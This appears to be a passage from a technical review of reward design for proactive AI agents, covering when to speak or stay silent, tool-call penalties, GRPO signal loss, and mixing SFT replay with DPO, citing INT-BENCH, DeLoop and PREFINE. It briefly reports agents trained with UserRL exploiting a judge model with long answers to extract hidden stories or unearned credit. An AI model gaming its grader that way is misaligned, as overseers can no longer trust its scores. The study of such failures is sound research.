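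A different fault is that some rewards score the content of an action and ignore its effect. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for every accurate remark and 0 for silence. It then scores higher by correcting a wrong date than by staying silent, even if a colleague is already typing the same correction. A reward based on the outcome would give no extra credit for that remark.

To repair this, a designer can pay b for silence when silence was right, charge d for an unwanted remark and charge m for a missed one. Let p be the probability that the moment calls for a remark, and let q be the average reward for a remark when one is needed. Speaking earns pq − (1 − p)d on average, and silence earns (1 − p)b − pm. The assistant should speak when

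p > (b + d) / (b + d + q + m).

When b and d are both zero, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always speak. The best policy depends only on the sum b + d, so in theory rewarding silence and penalising interruptions have the same effect. Intervention Value compares each action with doing nothing, which removes the credit for redundant help, but without a penalty it still favours any action with even a slight benefit.

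### INT-BENCH: what always intervening would earn

INT-BENCH, the tutoring test by Teo and colleagues, lets us measure this. It has 500 problems each in code debugging, maths and brain teasers. The simulated student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 43% of them alone. Four models with access to the reference solutions each acted as the teacher three times on every problem, for 18,000 episodes in all.

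The teachers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after seeing only 18% of the student's reasoning. The table shows how often they intervened when the student would have reached the right answer without help.

| Teacher | Code debugging | Maths | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 13% | 26% |

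Overall, GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved, and GPT-OSS-120B on 100%. On code problems, both typically intervened after little more than the first fifty characters, so they had almost nothing to judge by. Teo and colleagues tried to make GPT-5.2 wait longer on these problems by telling it to intervene only if truly necessary, showing it 300 characters at a time, and replacing the student with stronger models, including GPT-5.2 itself. It still intervened every time, almost always at the first opportunity.

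Gemini 3 Flash was much more selective in maths. It intervened in 37% of episodes overall, which works out to a rate of 13% in episodes the student would have solved and about 94% in the rest.

In episodes with an intervention, the answer changed from wrong to right 25.5% of the time and from right to wrong 5.4% of the time, a net gain of about 0.20 correct answers per intervention.

Suppose a teacher receives a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. Over 1,000 problems, a teacher that never intervenes scores 430. If each intervention adds 0.20 on average, a teacher that always intervenes scores 630, so rewarding correctness alone favours constant intervention. A penalty of c per intervention reduces that total to 630 − 1,000c, which is below 430 when c exceeds 0.20. The 630 figure is a slight extrapolation, because the gain was measured only in the 90% of episodes in which the teachers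 chose to intervene.

A penalty can also teach a model to be selective, because the gain varies by type of problem. The maths figure below is derived from the overall average and the other two figures.

| Problems | Student alone | Net gain per intervention | Best choice at a charge of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain teasers | 14.4% | 0.30 | Intervene |
| Code debugging | 45.2% | 0.17 | Stay silent |
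| Maths | 70.4% | about 0.12 | Stay silent |

A correctness reward can score an indiscriminate teacher above a well-informed one. Teachers who saw the student's whole attempt and its result, and so intervened in only 54% of episodes, gained 0.30 correct answers per intervention. Over 1,000 episodes, that gives 540 × 0.30 = 162 extra correct answers. Intervening in 90% of episodes with a gain of 0.20 each time gives 900 × 0.20 = 180. A penalty of only 0.05 per intervention makes the two scores equal, and a larger penalty puts the informed teacher ahead. These totals are approximate because Teo and colleagues could measure the gain for only 77% of the informed interventions.

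None of this explains why the four teachers intervened so much. Teo and colleagues did not train any model on this reward, so their results show only what a correctness reward would favour. Their prompt also asked the teacher to help the student solve problems efficiently, which may have encouraged early help.

Rewarding the final answer also encourages the teacher to give the solution away. When the student had to answer after the teacher's message without further reasoning, the gain on code problems rose from 0.17 to 0.24, so the messages probably already contained much of the solution.

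Including this help in the student's context didn't reliably make it better at similar problems. Teo and colleagues gave the student 100 new problems of each type that needed the same skills, along with the earlier problem, the teacher's message and the student's revised answer. Compared with having no such context, its accuracy changed by −2 percentage points in maths, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers, and none of these was a significant gain. Showing it only its earlier unaided attempt had similar effects. This is weak evidence about learning, because the student's parameters never changed and 100 problems are too few to detect a small effect. Still, a reward for the current answer doesn't include later benefits or harms.

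Fifty people also took the teacher's role on 30 of the brain teasers. When the reasoning appeared bit by bit, they intervened in 74% of episodes, on average about three quarters of the way through. The models intervened in 94% of episodes, about a quarter of the way through. On the six puzzles that the student would have solved, people intervened 37% of the time and models 72%. People revealed the full solution in 5.4% of their interventions, and models did so in 14.2% of theirs.

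Telling people the outcome hardly changed how often they spoke to a student who was right (40%), whereas the models stopped speaking to these students completely once told. Some of the human messages were praise, so intervening on a correct answer isn't always intrusive. People could also comment after reading the whole attempt, which may partly explain why they spoke later.

### What rewarding final answers did to tool use

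*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* provides the training evidence that INT-BENCH lacks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. After SFT, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only the final answer. During this second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on competition problems.

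To judge whether these calls were excessive, the researchers sampled many answers from each model before reinforcement learning and recorded the most calls made in any correct answer to each problem. The trained models consistently exceeded the average of these maximums. This doesn't prove that the calls were excessive, because the trained models also solved problems that the earlier ones could not.

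The researchers ran a better test with a second reward, starting from the models already trained on correctness. They sampled 32 attempts at each problem. A wrong answer earned −1, and the correct answer with the fewest calls earned 1. Other correct answers lost 0.05 per call, up to 16 calls. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and problems from two years of the AIME competition.

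| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, correctness reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, charge for calls | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, correctness reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
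| 32B, charge for calls | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The penalty cut calls by about two thirds for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 points for the larger one, so most of the removed calls were unnecessary.

The penalty for calls is small enough that the model still benefits from making useful ones. A correct answer with 16 calls gets a reward of at least 0.2, compared with −1 for a wrong answer. If a single call would guarantee the right answer, the model should skip it only when its chance of success without the call is above 97.5%. Calls aren't penalised when the answer is wrong, so the model can't get a higher reward by giving up on a hard problem after fewer calls.

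Two findings complicate this result. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model made fewer calls after training on correctness alone (0.5) than before training (1.0). This fits the theory, since rewarding correctness gives a model no incentive to use a tool on problems it can solve without one. And in further runs that varied the number of attempts and the randomness of sampling, the 7-billion-parameter models averaged between 4.7 and 5.1 calls, about as many as with the correctness reward. The researchers describe these runs as tests of the new reward, but they don't explain why the reduction in calls disappeared.

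DPO on the study's preference pairs, which favour runs with few tool calls, also reduced calls by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had already learned to use tools from a correctness reward, and by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy rose by 3 points for ReTool-32B and 1 point for Qwen3-8B. A developer can therefore use DPO to reduce a habit that the reward encouraged, without running reinforcement learning again.

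### Paying for correct silence

A phone assistant provides an example of a reward that pays for silence. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive Before Reasoning*, built one that follows what a user has been doing, through screenshots or a text record, and decides whether to suggest an action. A small gate model first screens out moments that need no suggestion. The others go to the Proactive Agent Reasoner (PAR), a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, which can still choose to stay silent. PAR trains with SFT and then with GRPO, using a reward with these main terms:

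| What the reward scores | Points |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right functions in the right order | up to 3.0 |
| Filling in their details correctly | up to 2.5 |
| Covering every function needed | 0.2 |
| Staying silent when no suggestion is needed | 6.0 |
| Making a suggestion when none is needed | −1.5 |
| Writing the output in a valid format | up to 0.5 |

The first three terms apply only when the agent should make a suggestion, and together they are worth 5.7 points. Without the 6 points for correct silence, the reward would be far higher for a good suggestion than for correctly making none.

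With these points, the threshold formula gives (6 + 1.5) / (6 + 1.5 + 5.7), or 0.57, so PAR should make a perfect suggestion only if the chance that the user needs it is above 57%. If it expects to earn only half the points for content, the threshold rises to 72%. These figures are rough because they leave out further credit for the decision itself, but they show that an agent unsure of what to suggest should be more certain that the user needs help before it speaks.

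Ding and colleagues tested the assistant on 3,660 cases and removed each training stage in turn. All four versions below include the gate. Success means suggesting the right functions with the right details.

| Training of the reasoner | False-action rate, screenshots | False-action rate, text | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 3.3% | 33.4% |
| GRPO only | 61.6% | 4.4% | 32.5% |
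| SFT only | 48.6% | 2.8% | 39.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 18.0% | 1.8% | 41.2% |

After SFT, GRPO removed most of the remaining false actions on screenshots without lowering overall success. But Ding and colleagues didn't test GRPO with only the reward for staying silent removed, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. They also didn't vary the point values.

The assistant also stayed silent too often, making no suggestion in 34.8% of the screenshot cases (about 640) although one was needed. The gate wrongly stopped only 239 needed suggestions in the entire test, so PAR itself must have made no suggestion in at least 400 of these cases. The high reward for silence may have contributed, since a suggestion based on a misread screenshot is likely to score low. Ding and colleagues don't report the missed-action rate before GRPO, so we can't tell whether this reward made the problem worse.

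### When every sampled response makes the same mistake

For a group of G responses to the same input, with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Leaving out refinements such as clipping, training moves the model in the direction

(1/G) × Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i | h).

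Suppose the agent should stay silent, but it speaks in all eight sampled responses. If the reward depends only on this decision, every response earns the same reward, say −1. The mean is also −1, so every advantage is zero. Raising the penalty to 100 changes nothing, because the mean falls to −100 too. The agent therefore gets no correction when it is most certain to interrupt.

SFT avoids this weakness because its label supplies the silent response that the agent never tried, and its gradient is close to its largest when the agent is almost certain to speak. A preference pair also supplies that response.

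The table gives the chance that a group includes at least one silence, which is 1 − p^G if the agent speaks with probability p.

| Probability of speaking | 8 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 3% |

When only one of eight responses is a correct silence, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce a rare silence, but only if the model samples one.

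This may be why GRPO without SFT left the phone assistant's false-action rate on screenshots near 61%, the same as with no training. GRPO after SFT reduced the rate from 49% to 18%. SFT may have made silence common enough for GRPO to compare it with speech. But SFT also taught the model the required output format, so the vanishing signal can't fully explain the difference. The same weakness helps explain why GRPO hardly changed Mendi and Bent's results in group conversations.

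Ding and colleagues used only groups in which between 10% and 90% of the eight responses were correct. This saves computing time, but the agent learns nothing about the moments left out. Without this filter, if all eight responses interrupted wrongly but some were better formatted, those would get positive advantages, and training would make the agent more likely to produce well-formatted interruptions.

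DAPO has a similar rule, which drops a group if its answers are all correct or all wrong. Applied as written, the rule drops groups in which the model always succeeds, sometimes with a tool and sometimes without, even though these groups would be the clearest evidence that the tool call was unnecessary. Sampling 32 attempts at each problem makes dropping them less likely, because the model has more chances to fail at least once.

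### Charging for repeated requests

Penalising every interaction equally can make an agent less useful. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that gather information over up to 15 turns and submit answers for a user to check. They first subtracted wU from the task reward, where U is the number of times the agent involves the user and w is the penalty for each time. Larger penalties reduced the number of requests but also lowered task performance, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the agent exploring less.

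Their method, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), charges only for a request that immediately follows another one:

r_t ← r_t − λ_ans, if the actions at turns t and t − 1 both involve the user.

An agent can avoid the penalty by gathering more information before it asks again. BAO also penalises failed attempts that stop early because the agent spent too long thinking. Before reinforcement learning, SFT on examples written by GPT-4o teaches the agent to plan its questions and revise its guesses.

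Yao and colleagues removed both penalties but kept the same SFT stage. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks, in which it had to work out a mathematical function, a hidden object or the twist in a story.

| Task | Actions involving the user, no penalties | With penalties | Task score, no penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 37.6% | 21.5% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
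| Hidden object | 52.9% | 18.7% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Story twist | 87.0% | 29.2% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With only the task reward, the agent spent up to 87% of its actions asking the user to check an answer. The penalties reduced these requests on all three tasks, and the score also improved on two of them. On the third, the function task, the score fell by 2 of 78 problems.

The story task also led agents to exploit the simulated user. Models trained with an earlier method, UserRL, repeatedly submitted long answers, which could confuse the judge model into revealing the hidden story or giving credit for a wrong answer. When a stronger model was used as the judge, UserRL's 4-billion-parameter agent kept 15% of its training reward, compared with 58% for BAO's.

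However, an agent can easily satisfy the rule without being considerate. The rule checks only the type of the previous action, so an agent could avoid the penalty by putting a pointless query between two requests. The tasks also have no null action, so they test whether an agent can ask less often, but not whether it can leave a user alone.

The penalty for a repeated request was only 0.002, on tasks where the reward for success was up to 1. Raising the penalty tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, reduced the share of actions that involved the user only from 24.2% to 20.6% on the function task. Its size may matter so little because GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, four with one repeated request and four with none. The first four receive −0.002 and the others 0, so their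 advantages are −1 and +1, as they would be with a penalty of 0.5.

Penalising questions can teach an agent never to ask them. On problems the agent can't solve, the penalty may be the only difference in reward between attempts, so training teaches it to ask less. If most of the training problems are too hard, the habit may spread to problems where a question would help. The tool-call reward in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* avoids this by giving every wrong answer a reward of −1, regardless of the number of tool calls.

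An agent can also learn to stay silent early in training, because it loses points by speaking before it has learned to give useful advice. Once it is silent in every sampled response, all the rewards in a group are equal, so GRPO provides no signal that a better remark would have scored higher.

### Rewarding good timing and accepted offers

Introducing the penalty gradually can reduce that risk. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for an assistant that listens to a conversation, such as a call between a loan officer and a client, and schedules tasks. It also replaces the single correct moment for each action with a window of turns in which the action would be appropriate. A language model marks these windows after reading the whole conversation.

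Their timing score is the share of proposed actions that come no later than the end of the window. If a window runs from turn 8 to turn 12, a proposal at turn 10 counts as timely, and so does one at turn 2. A separate false-trigger rate measures the share of actions marked as ready that fall outside the reference windows. One version of the reward combines these scores with the match between proposed and reference actions, and changes the weights during training:

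- In the first third, the match has a weight of 0.8 and timing 0.2, with no charge for false triggers.
- In the middle third, the match has a weight of 0.6 and timing 0.3, and the charge for false triggers has a weight of 0.1.
- In the last third, the match keeps its weight of 0.6, timing no longer counts, and the weight of the charge rises to 0.4.

The agent can therefore explore freely before the penalty for false triggers becomes large. A simpler version keeps fixed weights of 0.05 for timing and 0.01 for false triggers. Because it weights acting early five times as heavily as avoiding false triggers, it does little to restrain an overeager agent. The matching and timing scores are also divided by the number of actions proposed, so they are undefined when the agent proposes nothing. Unless the designer adds a value for correct silence, even a reward that handles timing carefully can leave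 that silence unrewarded.

ProActor's developers report that it timed its actions much better on two sets of conversations, and that those actions matched the reference actions about as well as those of strong existing systems. They found that scores from a language-model judge using written criteria for proactive behaviour were crucial to the better timing.

Users can supply the reward too. Proactive Agent, the 2024 project behind ProactiveBench, asked people to accept or reject an agent's proposed help and trained a reward model to predict their decisions. How well this teaches restraint depends on how a rejection is scored. If an accepted offer scores 1, and a rejected offer and silence both score 0, the agent should make an offer whenever acceptance is possible. If a rejection scores −1, the agent should make an offer only when the chance of acceptance is above 50%, and if a rejection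 scores −3, only when it is above 75%.

Even then, acceptance doesn't prove that the user needed help. A student may gladly take a hint when they would have found the answer alone a minute later, and the agent would still earn its full reward.

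## What supervised replay does to a model trained with DPO

Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two responses, training that removes an unwanted action can also damage the agent's ability to write valid tool calls. Developers often guard against this with supervised replay, usually of examples from an earlier SFT stage. But those examples may have taught the agent to act too often, in which case replaying them reinforces the habit.

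### How both responses can lose probability

Suppose that, after the message about the conference hall, the reference model gives silence (the chosen response) a probability of 0.2, a hasty correction (the rejected response) 0.5 and all other remarks 0.3. After some training, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89. Silence is now half as likely and the correction one-fiftieth as likely, so the margin has grown to log 25, or 3.2. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the agent stays silent less often.

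This can't happen when silence and the correction are the only options, because their probabilities add up to one. With longer outputs and more alternatives, an update that makes one tool call less likely can also make similar calls less likely, because all the responses depend on the same parameters. The margin still grows if the rejected call's probability falls further.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to stop repeating its tool calls. The average log-probability of the chosen actions fell from −44.0 to −51.1, and that of the rejected actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6. A fall of 7.1 makes a response about 1,200 times less likely. The agent still worked well after training, so a fall in both probabilities isn't always harmful.

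The outcome was much worse in *EmpDPO* (2026), which used DPO to control which words a text-to-speech model emphasises. For this kind of model, DPO treats a low error in removing noise from a recording as it would a high probability. Without replay, the errors on both the chosen and the rejected samples exploded after about 2,000 steps, and the model could no longer produce intelligible speech.

### Replay, anchors and later stages

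The joint loss adds an SFT term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO(h, y⁺, y⁻) − λ log π(y′ | h′).

Here h is the history of a preference pair, y⁺ is its chosen response and y⁻ is its rejected one. The replayed example has its own history h′ and label y′, and λ sets how strongly the model trains on it.

Developers combine SFT with DPO in three ways that are easy to confuse. *EmpDPO*, for instance, uses the word "replay" for the first two.

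- Supervised replay takes h′ and y′ from other examples. An assistant might replay a moment when somebody asked it for the conference schedule and it answered.
- A likelihood anchor uses the pair itself, with h′ = h and y′ = y⁺.
- A later SFT stage starts after DPO has ended. It has no preference loss to protect what DPO taught.

Anchoring to the chosen response and replaying labelled examples can push an agent in opposite directions. An anchor adds to DPO's push towards silence if the chosen response is silence, whereas replaying a labelled remark pushes the agent towards speaking. So it is hard to predict whether an agent will hold back more or less from knowing only that its developer "added SFT" to DPO.

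Replaying a tool call protects both the decision to make the call and its details, whereas the added pairs in *When2Call* mainly protected the details. Replay is therefore good at preserving needed actions, but it can also bring back unwanted ones.

### How little replay it takes to undo the restraint

The earlier example with two actions shows how strong this effect can be. The reference model speaks with probability 0.8, and every preference pair favours silence. After DPO with β = 0.1 has raised the probability of silence, q, from 0.2 to 0.8, it still pushes the log-odds towards silence with a strength of 0.043.

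Now add a replayed label that says "speak", from a moment that the model can't distinguish from this one. Its loss is −log(1 − q), which pushes the log-odds towards speech with strength q, or 0.8. The two pushes cancel when

λ × 0.8 = 0.043,

which gives λ = 0.054. A replay weight of about 5% is enough to stop DPO from making the agent any quieter. The table shows where training would settle with other weights.

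| λ | Final probability of silence |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 0.054 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |

At a weight of λ = 0.25 the agent speaks as often as it did before DPO, and at larger weights it speaks more often. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.1 because DPO's push towards silence hardly weakens as silence becomes more likely. Under greedy decoding, the agent would always stay silent at weights below about 0.093 and always speak at weights above that.

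These figures assume that the decision is a single choice between two outputs, that training continues until the pushes balance, and that there is one replayed label for each preference pair. Two labels per pair would halve the critical weight. Most importantly, the figures assume that the model can't tell the two moments apart. If it could do so perfectly, the DPO loss would change its behaviour at one moment and the replay loss at the other, and replay would protect needed remarks without bringing back unwanted ones. Real models can partly tell the moments apart, so their results fall between these two cases.

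Replay pulls the agent towards the proportions in the replayed data, as SFT does, so it doesn't have to favour speech. If a share s of the replayed labels at these moments are silence, the SFT term pushes towards speech with strength q − s. With half of them silence, the push at q = 0.8 is only 0.3, and λ would have to reach 0.14 to cancel DPO. With 80% silence, the SFT term has no effect at this q, and with more it helps DPO.

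A developer who wants the model to keep its restraint therefore needs to include null actions in the replay set, in situations similar to those in the preference pairs. Many tool-calling datasets contain few or no null actions, so replaying them unchanged would be a poor choice. Replaying only null actions would risk over-suppression.

### DeLoop: turning repeated calls into rejected responses

*DeLoop* has the most detailed published evidence on mixing SFT with DPO to remove an unwanted action. The action, which Chen and colleagues call a loop, is repeating a tool call with the same arguments and getting an identical result. The loop rate is the share of tasks with at least one loop.

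The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the coordinates (3, 0). It doesn't mark this server as visited, so a second search returns the same coordinates. Later it marks the server and moves on.

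That run supplies its own preference pair. The repeated search is the rejected response, and marking the server is the chosen one. More generally, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the agent on training tasks and finds every call that repeats an earlier call and its result.
2. For each repeat, it looks for the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call.
3. It pairs the two actions with the history just before the repeat. If the agent never escaped the loop, it makes no pair.
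4. It trains the agent on these pairs with DPO, at β = 0.05.

Nobody has to label anything, and the run doesn't have to succeed. Of the 8,000 pairs, 82.6% came from failed runs.

Agents on long tasks often have to summarise their history to save space, and this makes loops more common. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. The table compares ways of training the agent that works with summaries.

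| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| SFT weighted by the loop signal | 42.3% | 19.0% |
| SFT on the chosen actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO with a likelihood anchor | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| GRPO with a penalty for each loop | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DPO on the pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% |

All three kinds of SFT reduced loops, but far less than DPO did, and the resulting agents solved fewer tasks than the untrained agent. Weighting the examples by the loop signal did not bring SFT level with DPO. The cleanest comparison is between DPO and SFT on the chosen actions, because both used the same 8,000 pairs and SFT only left out the rejected actions. Agentic-DPO lacked this comparison, which here showed that the rejected actions clearly mattered.

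The chosen actions mattered too. When Chen and colleagues kept the rejected actions but replaced each chosen action with a random one from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%. It was 36.1% when they used a chosen action from another pair instead. On a separate set of tasks, an agent trained on random pairs from its own runs had a loop rate of 69.5%, slightly above the untrained agent's 66.1%.

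The method also worked on other models, cutting the loop rate from 43.7% to 2.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 38.5% to 12.9% in Qwen3-32B. The share of tasks Qwen3-32B solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. When a simple software rule blocked repeated calls instead, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the rule.

The 8-billion-parameter agent looped less after training partly because it stopped earlier. It took 4.67 steps per task, down from 15.00, and a shorter run has fewer chances to loop. But it also looped less at the same stage of a task, with loops falling from 22.3% to 4.1% of its actions between the sixth and tenth steps.

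Some repeated calls are useful, because the agent has changed something and needs to check the result. By the published rates, the training cut loops from about 3.7 to 0.1 per task, but also cut these useful repeats from about 1.6 to 0.3. The agent solved as many tasks as before, so most of the lost checks probably didn't matter in CodeGym. The same training could be harmful in a setting where checking is important.

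CodeGym has no null action, so an agent that avoids a loop must make a different call or submit a final answer. At 250 held-out points where the untrained agent had looped, the trained agent submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It learned more from the pairs about what to avoid than about what to do instead, as it chose the action recorded in the data no more often than before training (19.2% of the time, against 20.8%).

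### Why a likelihood anchor brought the loops back

The anchor raised the loop rate from 6.1% to 27.0% and lowered the share of tasks the agent solved from 25.9% to 21.3%. During training without the anchor, the rejected actions became far less likely and the chosen ones slightly less likely. With it, the average log-probability of the chosen actions rose from −43.6 to −3.1, and that of the rejected actions rose from −40.4 to −28.7. The margin times β ended at 1.44 with the anchor and 4.25 without it.

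Chen and colleagues explain this by the share of the upward push on the chosen action that comes from the preference loss. For a chosen action of n tokens, it is

ρ = βg / (βg + α/n),

where g is the pair's DPO weight, which starts at 0.5, and α is the strength of the anchor, which they set to 1. Without an anchor the share is 1. For an action of 40 tokens (an invented length), βg and α/n are both 0.025 at the start, so the share is one half. By the time βm reaches 1.44, g has fallen to 0.19 and the share to 0.28. The loss has become mostly imitation, and imitation of the chosen actions alone left a loop rate of 37.7%.

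The formula alone doesn't explain why the loops became more likely than before training. This probably happened because the chosen and rejected actions resemble each other. Both are usually tool calls in the same format, often for the same task, so training the model to write one also makes it better at writing the other. DPO has to counteract this effect to make the rejected actions less likely, and the anchor strengthens the effect by training the model further on the chosen actions.

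This would matter less if the chosen response were silence, which doesn't resemble a tool call.

The quality of the chosen responses may also matter. Agentic-DPO did worse without its anchor, which Chen and Yuille added to stop the preference loss from making the expert's action less likely and to keep the agent's output close to valid syntax. Their chosen actions came from an expert, while most of DeLoop's came from runs that failed, and each was the agent's response to a later situation than the one in which DPO trains the agent to prefer it. It is reasonable to train the agent to prefer such an action to a useless repeat, but less reasonable to train it to copy the action. The anchored agent solved exactly as many tasks as the one trained only to imitate.

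Two further results from *DeLoop* fit this explanation loosely. On pairs that used task success to choose the better action, the anchor raised the loop rate only from 34.7% to 37.3%. On a mixture that included the agent's own recoveries from other environments, the anchor raised it from 19.0% to 42.1%. But the two projects also differ in their tasks, models and values of β. Chen and colleagues report only one anchor strength, and a much weaker anchor might have done little harm.

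### SFT after DPO

A separate experiment in *DeLoop* tested the order of the stages. After DPO, Chen and colleagues trained the agent with SFT on solved CodeGym runs, then with a final round of DPO.

| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.5% | 16.4% | 4.74 |
| DPO, then SFT | 29.7% | 12.5% | 10.79 |
| DPO, then SFT, then DPO | 2.3% | 21.1% | 4.62 |

SFT brought back many of the loops, even though all its demonstrations were successful. The failure rates published for Qwen3-8B imply that nearly four in ten of the untrained agent's successful runs contained at least one loop. If the demonstrations came from similar runs, the agent was relearning to repeat calls. This is the same problem as replaying action labels from moments when the agent should have stayed silent, and the remedy would be to remove the repeated calls from the demonstrations before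 training on them.

The final round of DPO removed the loops again, and Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO must come last. In their main evaluation, a second pass of DPO over the same pairs reached a loop rate of 1.7% without any SFT, so the SFT stage in the middle doesn't explain the low rate. That stage may have helped the agent solve more tasks, since the three-stage sequence raised the success rate from 16.4% to 21.1%, while the second pass of DPO alone hardly changed it. But the percentages fit a test of 128 tasks, in which case the gain is about six tasks.

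*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also supports putting DPO last. It trained models that work with images on preference data from a different model family. The most stable approach was to run SFT on the chosen responses first, then use the resulting model as the reference for DPO. SFT makes the model more likely to produce the chosen responses before DPO compares them with the rejected ones.

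None of these experiments mixed the two losses as replay does. During replay, the preference loss still counteracts each step back towards the old behaviour, so the loops might not have returned as much. How much they returned would depend on λ and on how many repeats the demonstrations contained.

### Evidence for adding an SFT term

The strongest result in favour of mixing comes from simulated robots. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) started with control policies that earned high rewards but often broke safety limits. They wanted to make the policies safer without losing the rewards. For each task, they had 100 recordings of safe behaviour and 20 of unsafe behaviour.

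At each state in a safe recording, the recorded action is the chosen one, and an action the current policy would take is the rejected one. The loss adds an anchor on the recorded action. In unsafe recordings, the roles reverse and there is no anchor. The table shows the published results averaged over the seven Safety Gym tasks. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
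| Original | 0.83 | 6.71 |
| Imitation of safe recordings | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Preference learning without an anchor | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| *PREFINE* | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Imitation alone left the policies unsafe on average. Preference learning alone made them much safer but cut their reward by more than half. On HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, preference learning alone had a safety cost of zero but lowered the reward from 0.99 to 0.28, while *PREFINE* kept a reward of 0.86 with a safety cost of 0.15.

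That method without an anchor also differs from *PREFINE* in other ways, so Verma and colleagues ran their own method with a plain DPO loss. The cost was even lower than with the anchor, but the reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 steps. They describe the result as overly conservative. This is a clear case of over-suppression, which the SFT term prevented.

The SFT term used safe recordings that were also selected for high reward, so they showed the policy how to move both well and safely. The result may not carry over to a language model choosing between sending a message and staying silent, because a robot's movements are continuous. It does show how an SFT term can preserve useful activity while the preference loss removes harmful activity.

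Results for chat models are mixed. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) trained versions of Llama-3-8B with DPO, with and without an anchor. For each of two prompt sets, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, one version learned from existing responses and another from responses the model had generated itself. The first three columns of scores are averages over eight benchmarks, including maths, general knowledge and following instructions. The last two give the win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares chat answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

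| Preference pairs | Before | DPO | DPO with anchor | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| HelpSteer2, own responses | 62.5 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 29.6% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 55.2 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| UltraFeedback, own responses | 62.5 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 38.4% | 39.0% |

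In the first row, much of the gain came from maths. DPO lowered the score on grade-school problems from 37.1 to 32.5, and DPO with an anchor raised it to 42.1. Here the anchor protected an existing skill, as developers hope it will. In the second row, the anchor lowered the score for following instructions from 54.1 to 48.2 and lowered the scores on two tests of common sense.

The last row may contain a copying error, because all eight scores behind DPO's average of 62.1 are identical to those listed for a different method in the second setting. In the other three rows, the anchor raised the benchmark average once, lowered it once and barely changed it once, and it lowered the Arena-Hard score each time. Rashidinejad and Tian tuned the anchor's strength separately for each setting, so the amount of SFT may also differ between rows.

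They also prove that an anchor can't always protect a model that is already good. In their example there are three possible responses, and the reference model already favours the best one. That response rarely appears in the preference data, and by chance a rater rejects it. DPO then makes it much less likely. With a probability of at least about 10%, the trained model loses more than 0.1 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1, however strong the anchor is. The anchor can't prevent this because it raises the probability of chosen responses only, and the best response was never chosen.

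The same applies to an assistant's rare but important remarks. If a warning appears only once in the preference data and the annotator wrongly marks silence as better, an anchor will reinforce the error. Replaying a correct example of that warning could counteract the error.

### Choosing what to replay, and how much

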